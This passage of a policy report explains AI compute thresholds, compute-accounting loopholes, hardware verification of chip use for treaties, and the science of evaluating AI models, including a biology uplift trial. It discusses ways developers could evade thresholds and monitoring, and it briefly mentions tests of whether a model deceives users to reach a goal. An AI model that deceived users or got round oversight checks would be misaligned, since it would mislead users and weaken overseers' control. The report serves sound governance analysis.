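The text published by the New York State Senate sets the threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Lawmakers adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states also consider company size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says a "large" frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois has also passed a law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

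The 10^26 figure has outlasted President Biden's order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above that threshold and to share the results of safety tests. The order also set a threshold for data centers, requiring owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) dates the order's revocation to January 20, 2025. The revocation left the United States without a federal compute threshold of this kind.

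The American line is ten times as high as the European one, so the 10,000 chips in the example pass the European line in a month but would need more than nine months to pass California's. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5, which put both models above the European line and below the American one.

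### Deciding what to count

The formulas are simple, but a developer has to decide which computations belong to the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. They tell developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 examples of training data with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discarded, and research that only added to its engineers' knowledge.

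The guidelines accept either formula, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. This allowance is sensible because developers often have to estimate the figure in advance. But it means a developer can honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, when the true total is 1.17 × 10^25.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined both methods for the Commission in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* and concluded that the field needs standard methods. Europe has no official standard, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

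Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, treat the problem more like financial accounting, in which the people who keep the books have reasons to make a number look small. They propose seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including work that is not strictly part of training.
2. Leave out the computing behind resources that were already freely available.
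3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules do not discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, and let either one trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

The sixth principle addresses a simple way to get around thresholds. Data written by people costs a lot of money but takes almost no compute, while data written by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, so a developer can lower either its compute or its spending by switching from one to the other. An earlier text of New York's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. A developer could avoid that part of the definition by staying under either number.

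The second principle creates a loophole. A developer could release a half-finished model to the public, resume training and claim that the first half was a free resource. To close it, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. The Commission's guidelines seem to leave a similar gap. They exempt the computing behind publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could publish its own synthetic data to qualify for the exemption.

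Casper and colleagues say they know of only two earlier sets of public guidelines. One was the draft from the Commission, which is a regulator, and the other came from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies subject to regulation. One of the paper's three authors works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The three sets of guidelines differed most on whether to count the training of a "teacher" model.

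### How many chips there are

Adding up one developer's compute is easier than finding out who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

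Far fewer chips have been located than matched to an owner. Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. Still, if the 4.5 million chips without a named owner performed like those in the example, they would be enough for 450 clusters of 10,000, each able to pass the European threshold in a month.

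### Nuclear bookkeeping

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Part of their job is to audit accounts of nuclear material, much as a shop takes stock. At the end of each period, the operator of a plant measures what it holds and works out a balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for." If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If it measures 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. This happens even when no one has taken any, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors check whether the difference is larger than these causes would explain.

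Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. A large plant can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent measurement error would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals, cameras and visits.

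The same arithmetic applies to compute, with 10^25 FLOP as the significant quantity. A data center with 100,000 of the chips in the example performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A 5 percent error in its utilization figure comes to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a training run above the European threshold. At full strength, those chips would pass the threshold in three days, so monthly accounts could reveal a forbidden run only after it had finished. Compute inspectors, too, would need evidence beyond the accounts, so researchers are working on ways to count operations on the chip itself.

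The balance equation works better for chips than for computing. Chips, like plutonium, are physical objects, so an inspector can compare the number a factory shipped with the number in the building. Missing plutonium still exists and may be found, but an operation is over as soon as a chip performs it. An inspector who arrives after an undeclared training run therefore has to rely on records. The run does leave behind a model, but it may fit on a few disks.

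### Where the comparison breaks down

The significant quantity for plutonium depends on physics and does not shrink every year, although some physicists think a skilled bomb maker could manage with much less than 8 kilograms. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling because researchers find more efficient ways to train. If it halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and the 10,000 chips could train it in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that more and more actors would then be able to break an agreement, and that finding hidden data centers would become impractical before other kinds of enforcement did.

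Gupta and colleagues go further and call the 10^26 line arbitrary. They cite image-recognition models that became more accurate in less than a year while the computing they needed fell by 42 percent. That figure is for processing a single image, not for training a model, so it supports their point only indirectly. They also cite a model that outlines objects in pictures better than a Google model with about 18 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that a small specialized model can beat a large general one at its specialty, but weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which the thresholds are meant for.

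A developer can also split a training run between two cloud companies. The legal total stays the same, but neither provider sees a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting requirement. They suggest that providers also monitor the rate of computing, since a customer in a hurry needs a very large cluster even for half a run. Nuclear inspectors are familiar with this tactic, because a thief could take a little plutonium at a time. A half-trained model is easier to move, though, since the developer can send it over the internet.

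Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable teacher, is harder to account for. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less training. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer used outputs from its stronger R1 model. V3's widely quoted training budget of $6 million left out the cost of R1. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the teacher's training, but the final version of July 2025 lets developers exclude it.

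Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher model with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 5 × 10^24 is half the European threshold of 10^25, because it excludes the teacher's own training, even if that took 10^26. A more selective developer could exceed the threshold with the same student. If the teacher generated ten trillion tokens and the developer discarded nine trillion, generating them would add 2 × 10^25.

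New York's earlier text would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The replacement definition is based on the model's own training and fine-tuning.

Training totals also leave out the computing that a model does when someone uses it. Many current models reason through a problem before they answer, and they often do better when they reason for longer. The 300-billion-parameter model in the example needs about 6 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer takes 3 × 10^14 operations, and one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is 2.7 × 10^25 operations in both cases. A cloud company's records would show the extra computing, so compute accounting can capture it even though the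 legal thresholds do not.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main training run, partly because later training usually took only about 1 percent as much computing power. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores. The European and American rules include later training, so on this point they have held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice.

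### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of what a model can do and an even cruder measure of danger. They argue that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what precautions the developer must take. They say better indicators of risk exist, but these are much harder to measure, and some are available only after the developer has trained or released the model. They would also adjust the threshold over time, downward as training becomes more efficient and upward if large models turn out to be safer than regulators feared.

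Treating compute thresholds as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that they cover harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the regulator can reduce its scrutiny. The answer works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't flag them for scrutiny at all. Heim and Koessler argue that evading a threshold is self-defeating, since training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. That was a reasonable argument about ordinary training, but a developer who uses distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives up much less capability.

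The reply also does not carry over easily to a treaty. A domestic regulator can follow up with tests and correct a badly placed threshold later. If two rival governments agreed to ban training runs above some limit, the limit itself would be the rule, and each would have to worry about what the other could achieve just below it.

As a partial remedy, European law lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. To use that power well, the Commission needs other evidence of what the model can do.

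## Verifying the use of AI chips

The compute thresholds now in law depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check what companies report. A domestic regulator can work with self-reporting for a while, because it can demand records and punish a company that lies. A government that agrees with a rival to limit training runs cannot fine the rival, so it has to find out for itself how the rival is using its chips.

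### Safeguards and treaty checks

Panda and McKeon accuse AI writers of blurring the difference between safeguards and arms control checks. That difference affects what the technology has to prove. Panda and McKeon describe safeguards as verification within a state, even though an international agency does the checking, because the question is whether a civilian program really is civilian.

In arms control, each government judges whether the others are keeping to an agreement. Verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty involved intrusive inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, relies mainly on about 300 remote sensor stations.

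*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification systems. The strongest have had no known major failure, although the record would not include undetected violations, and Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail. Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

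An agreement to limit training runs would need two kinds of verification. The American government would have to check American companies, which resembles safeguards, and the Chinese government would have to confirm that the Americans had done so honestly, which resembles arms control. A device can be good enough for the first purpose but useless for the second. For example, an American regulator might accept a signed report from an Nvidia chip, but a Chinese inspector would want to know who could make the chip sign a false one.

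Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding unmonitored chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the first task gets most of the attention. Their conclusions are about whether each task is technically possible. They do not model how two governments would check each other's enforcement, and satisfying a suspicious rival might be harder.

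### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten start from an arrangement in which every AI chip sits in a known facility, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measuring equipment. They think verifying the chips' use is already a solvable problem in this setting, because an inspector who cannot tell what the chips are doing can have the power cut. That is true, but a shutdown is unattractive to a country that has just paid for the data center. Most proposed mechanisms are meant to avoid one by letting permitted work continue while someone checks it.

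Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself, is the closest to everyday use. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. When it starts up, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The inspector checks the signature using a public key from the manufacturer. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

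A valid attestation response proves that something holding the chip's key is running approved firmware at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip has been computing, unless the firmware also keeps a log. The proof holds only if nobody has extracted the key and the manufacturer is honest. Cloud companies already use attestation to show customers that nobody has altered the machines that process their data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are trying to use attestation to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. The paper also warns that firmware checks on existing chips do not fully withstand physical attacks. This matters under a treaty because the government under suspicion possesses the chips.

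Equipment outside the chip avoids the question of who controls the key. Training a large model draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, and data centers already meter their power use. Inspectors can use the readings to estimate roughly how many chips are busy and check the developer's compute accounts against that estimate. They cannot tell from the readings whether the chips are training a model or running something else, such as a climate simulation, on similar hardware. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside.

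Network traffic should reveal more. After each step of training, the chips must share their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 300 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections take up 600 gigabytes. If the two halves of a data center were connected only by a link of one gigabit per second, sending the corrections across once would take 80 minutes, making it too slow to train one model on the whole site. Each half could still use a finished model to answer the public's questions, because that doesn't require exchanging corrections.

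Five of the eight proposals include limits on communication between chips, but using such limits to enforce a treaty is still only a proposal. The limits depend on large training runs needing constant communication. Researchers are learning to train with less of it, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this among the trends that will make a compute limit harder to maintain. They also leave open whether equipment outside the chip can cover every case.

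*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that an inspector check what a training run did by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and keeps the data and settings. The chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model, so the developer cannot invent a different training history later. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept.

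Checking a random sample of intervals reduces the computing an inspector needs. Suppose a declared run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 50, using 6 percent of the original computing. If the developer has lied about only five, the chance falls to about one in four. An inspector can therefore use re-running to confirm that a declared run was broadly what the developer said it was, but not to find out what undeclared chips were doing. The inspector also needs to use the developer's data and half-finished models, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. At the scale of a frontier model, the method is still only a proposal.

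On-chip counting of operations is the most ambitious of these ideas. Petrie and Aarne describe a version called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) in a study that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. Its two main parts are a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects it and the AI chip from tampering. The guarantee processor monitors the data going in and out of the AI chip and checks the work against a rule. To enforce a compute limit, it would keep a running count of operations, sign the count, and stop the AI chip if the total passed the limit. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so the processors would also have to combine their counts over encrypted connections without counting any work twice.

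If the parties only want to verify what has already happened, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. If a government wants to rely on a promise about the future, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in, because otherwise the other side could remove the guarantee processor if it changed its mind. Ansari would accept evidence of tampering, since IAEA safeguards don't make cheating impossible either.

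Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other designs. One spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The blocks are hard to remove, but each is physically exposed. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but it is also a single point of failure. The cheapest design uses counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers it the weakest defense against a determined cheat because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

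In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip counting among those that still lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but by their own estimates nothing built into the chip could meet that date. They estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Third parties could move faster by replacing a part that connects the chip to the network, but an attacker could more easily separate that part from the chip.

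The verification mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature, which Ansari calls a structural mismatch. Billing records and power meters work today, but they suit a regulator overseeing companies that cooperate.

### Bringing new chips under monitoring

A chip registry would record each chip at the factory and every transfer until the chip reached a monitored facility, where inspectors could compare the registry with the chips installed. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry. It would show where each chip should be, provided that owners report honestly or inspectors can count the chips on site.

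*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such reporting to the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant's operator itemizes all the material there. The AI version would list processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and would stay confidential, as nuclear declarations do. Listing hardware is easy enough, but Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

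Koopmanschap and Barten think this task, too, is technically solvable, because so few factories can make the chips and their memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips in the next few years. The United States is already trying to solve a narrower version of the problem, but with much weaker tools, to stop smugglers from taking American-designed chips to China.

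A location check tests whether a chip is still in roughly the right place. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers of fiber away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the signal may have taken an indirect route or waited in a queue. The check works only if the signing key is still inside the chip, and it can't detect what the chip is doing.

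Parts of this already work. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100 chips. Two sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across data centers. APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* describes Nvidia software that would show customers which country a chip is in, starting with the Blackwell generation. Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, and a customer who has smuggled chips is unlikely to report where they are.

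The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check on advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options: periodic on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, location pings through a landmark server, or another mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce chooses.

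*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Secretary up to a year to impose the requirement and calls for only one of the mechanisms. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, whereas some nuclear inspections are. The criticism is fair because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

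In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) of Michigan drafted a version of the act that would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By July the act seemed likely to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office. It was still pending on December 3. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

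The two sides disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a physicist and Illinois congressman who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The demonstration and Alphabet's reported practice make Foster's account plausible, although it is easier for a company to track chips in its own buildings than for a government to track them in other people's.

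The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and would add security holes. It cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994. A location ping is much less intrusive than that. The comparison better fits the time-limited operating licenses for chips that Foster (2025) proposed alongside location checks in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Anyone who could forge or withhold those licenses could switch off other people's data centers. Foster intends to introduce a licensing bill in 2027.

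### Finding chips outside the system

If registries tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. That search is the hardest of the three tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. The main clue is the large cooling equipment these sites need, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller data centers can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

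The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis, which tested a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites are still likely to be harder to find, because they look more ordinary and there are more of them. One estimate puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

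Electricity records have the same limitation. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use electricity on a similar scale.

The limit matters because some of the proposed thresholds are low. Four of the eight proposals would ban training outright above a set total, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the speeds used earlier for compute accounting, 10,000 chips take a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips, well below the size satellites can reliably detect, would reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Detection will therefore be the first of the three tasks to fail as training becomes more efficient and thresholds have to drop.

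All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. About a million chips may have no traceable owner, so the number of missing chips alone does not limit secret sites to a reassuring size.

Nuclear inspectors also use sources other than satellites. Baker notes that the IAEA receives tips from national intelligence agencies and investigates suspicious sites. Its staff also use a database that is updated twice a day with news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, which analysts sort by country. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public equivalent for AI, because they would not need any government's permission. Such a database would find large commercial projects more easily than military ones, because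 companies advertise their work.

### Access that reassures and access that exposes

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was about protecting secrets as well as seismology. Daley points out that inspectors who came to check a suspicious tremor could also spy.

Remote measurement and on-site inspection can substitute for each other. Suppose seismologists could explain all but 100 tremors a year, and one of the 100 was a secret nuclear test. Inspecting three of them at random would give a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and inspecting seven would give a 7 percent chance. If better instruments reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. In this example, better seismographs help far more than four extra inspections and expose nothing new at the sites.

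*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the underlying problem in general terms. According to Daley, the paper argues that a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the first state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some amount of access reassures one side without exposing the other too much. With AI, a list of data centers could also serve as a list of targets, and detailed records of a training run could reveal how to repeat it.

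Daley tests this on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. A joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records and could request access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give warning, which Daley assumes both governments want, but would not cap either country's progress.

He argues that even then the familiar problems of verification would make one another worse. Inspectors who want more assurance ask for more detailed records, which expose more secrets. If the developer supplies vaguer records, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement use it to demand more access. Better AI analysis does not clearly help, because it can find both more violations and more secrets in the same records. Each side then has a reason to hand over less as the other's tools improve.

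The argument is convincing for raw records such as power readings and network logs. A log that looks harmless when it is shared might reveal a training method to a better model a year later, and by then nobody can take it back. A count of missiles doesn't become more revealing as AI models improve. But Daley describes the mechanism without measuring it, so it is unclear how often the loop would defeat an agreement that both governments wanted.

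Researchers who design verification hardware reasonably reply that an inspector needs to know whether the work followed the rules, and can learn this without seeing the records. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor would check the records inside the secure enclosure and release a signed statement that the work had complied. The statement would contain too little information for any future model to extract a training method from it. The neutron measurements used to distinguish the two Soviet missiles are a rough precedent, because they gave treaty inspectors the answer they needed without a full examination of the warheads.

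Baker argues that such methods would leave governments exposed only in ways they have accepted before. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Privacy-preserving methods ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but mostly for chips that inspectors already know about. A signature from a declared chip can't show whether a suspicious building contains undeclared ones. Inspectors have to go inside, and if they find a weapons laboratory with no undeclared chips, the host has exposed a secret site even though it wasn't hiding any chips there.

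The methods also require both governments to trust the device. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that outsiders can audit, so that nobody can hide a backdoor in it. But a published design does not prove that the installed chips match it, so each side would probably want to take some chips away and examine them. This is an improvement because it exposes hardware instead of models, but inspectors would still need access to the chips.

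False alarms would be another problem. If a million chips each reported once a day and one report in a million wrongly indicated a violation, inspectors would get an average of one false alarm a day. A developer could resolve some of these by repeating the check. To resolve the rest, it might have to show inspectors the records that the system was supposed to keep confidential.

Baker considers the difficulties separately and calls each one manageable if some nuclear agreement worked despite one at least as bad. Daley argues that the difficulties interact, so a treaty may be unmanageable even if each problem is manageable on its own. Baker also says the conclusion depends on preparations, including years of hardware research, and thinks governments are less willing to accept costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

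Baker's advice on where to start is more persuasive, because it relies less on hardware that nobody has built. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered whole nuclear programs, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. For AI, the two governments could begin by declaring their data centers above 10 megawatts and letting each other meter the power. Satellites can find most of those sites anyway, so declaring them would reveal little new information.

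## Evaluation science: measuring what AI models can do

Even with complete records of a training run, a government would have to guess what the finished model can do unless someone tested it. Heim and Koessler also relied on such tests to follow up their compute thresholds.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, testers give the model a few hundred questions and count the correct answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In more elaborate evaluations, a model spends hours trying to break into a computer network, or volunteers attempt a difficult job with its help.

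This kind of testing is already routine. The AI Security Institute, a British government organization founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It is much less clear what an official can conclude from the results.

### From a score to a measurement

Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 hacking puzzles. Before a government can use that score as a measurement, the testers must state what quantity it measures, show that the test is valid and reliable, determine the score's error, and establish how the score relates to real harm.

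Unlike the share of a set of puzzles that a model solves, "hacking ability" is not a defined quantity until someone specifies which tasks count and how much. Epoch AI has tried to define a more general quantity with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The overall ranking does not show that Astra leads in mathematics but trails Fable in software engineering. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, presumably because Epoch AI had re-estimated the index. That two-point change is as large as the gap between the two models in Lee's ranking.

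A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) uses the example of a bar exam. A good result is a reasonable basis for predicting how a law student will do in practice, because people who pass usually have other skills that lawyers need, but a model can pass without them.

Reliability means that repeating the test gives much the same result. Testers of people usually want to know whether a test is consistent across many individuals, but testers of AI often check a single system, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reworded questions about sexism, racism and morality, reversed the order of the possible answers, and changed the punctuation at the end. The study then counted how many of a model's answers stayed the same. Because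 rewording can change people's answers too, it also gave the questions to 150 Americans for comparison.

A test can be reliable without being valid. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) examines whether models can stand in for people in surveys. On one set of questions about values, people gave the same answer to different wordings about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. In most tests that would be a perfect result, but here it showed that the models imitated people poorly.

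The simplest kind of error comes from the choice of questions. If p is the share of questions a model answers correctly and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 80 out of 100 puzzles, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so its success rate on puzzles of this kind probably lies between 72 and 88 percent. A rival model that scored 84 might not be any better. The standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or for differences between the puzzles and real hacking.

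The link between a model's measured capabilities and actual harm is the hardest to establish. Even a very accurate measurement of hacking skill would not be enough to predict how many more companies criminals would rob, because that also depends on who can get the model, what those people could already do without it, and how well the companies defend themselves.

### Capability tests, tests of tendencies and uplift trials

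In a capability test, testers try to get the best performance they can out of a model. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since someone with better instructions or tools might have succeeded.

Tests of tendencies examine what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user to reach a goal. This behaviour depends on the situation, so testers need a range of realistic ones. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes checking a model for worrying tendencies before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

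A human-uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. It needs a control group, since some people would succeed anyway.

The three differ in biology, for example. Testers can check whether a model answers difficult questions about viruses, whether it helps someone who has announced a plan to hurt people, or whether beginners get further in a laboratory when they can consult it. A model could answer the questions very well and still help the beginners very little.

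### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

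The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered in advance that their main measure of success would be finishing the three core tasks.

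Four people with AI finished (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances of finishing by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

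The less demanding measures looked better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

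Before the trial, concern rested largely on benchmarks in which models outperformed experts on questions about laboratory work. The trial shows that these scores poorly predict what a beginner will achieve. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because keeping cells alive is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

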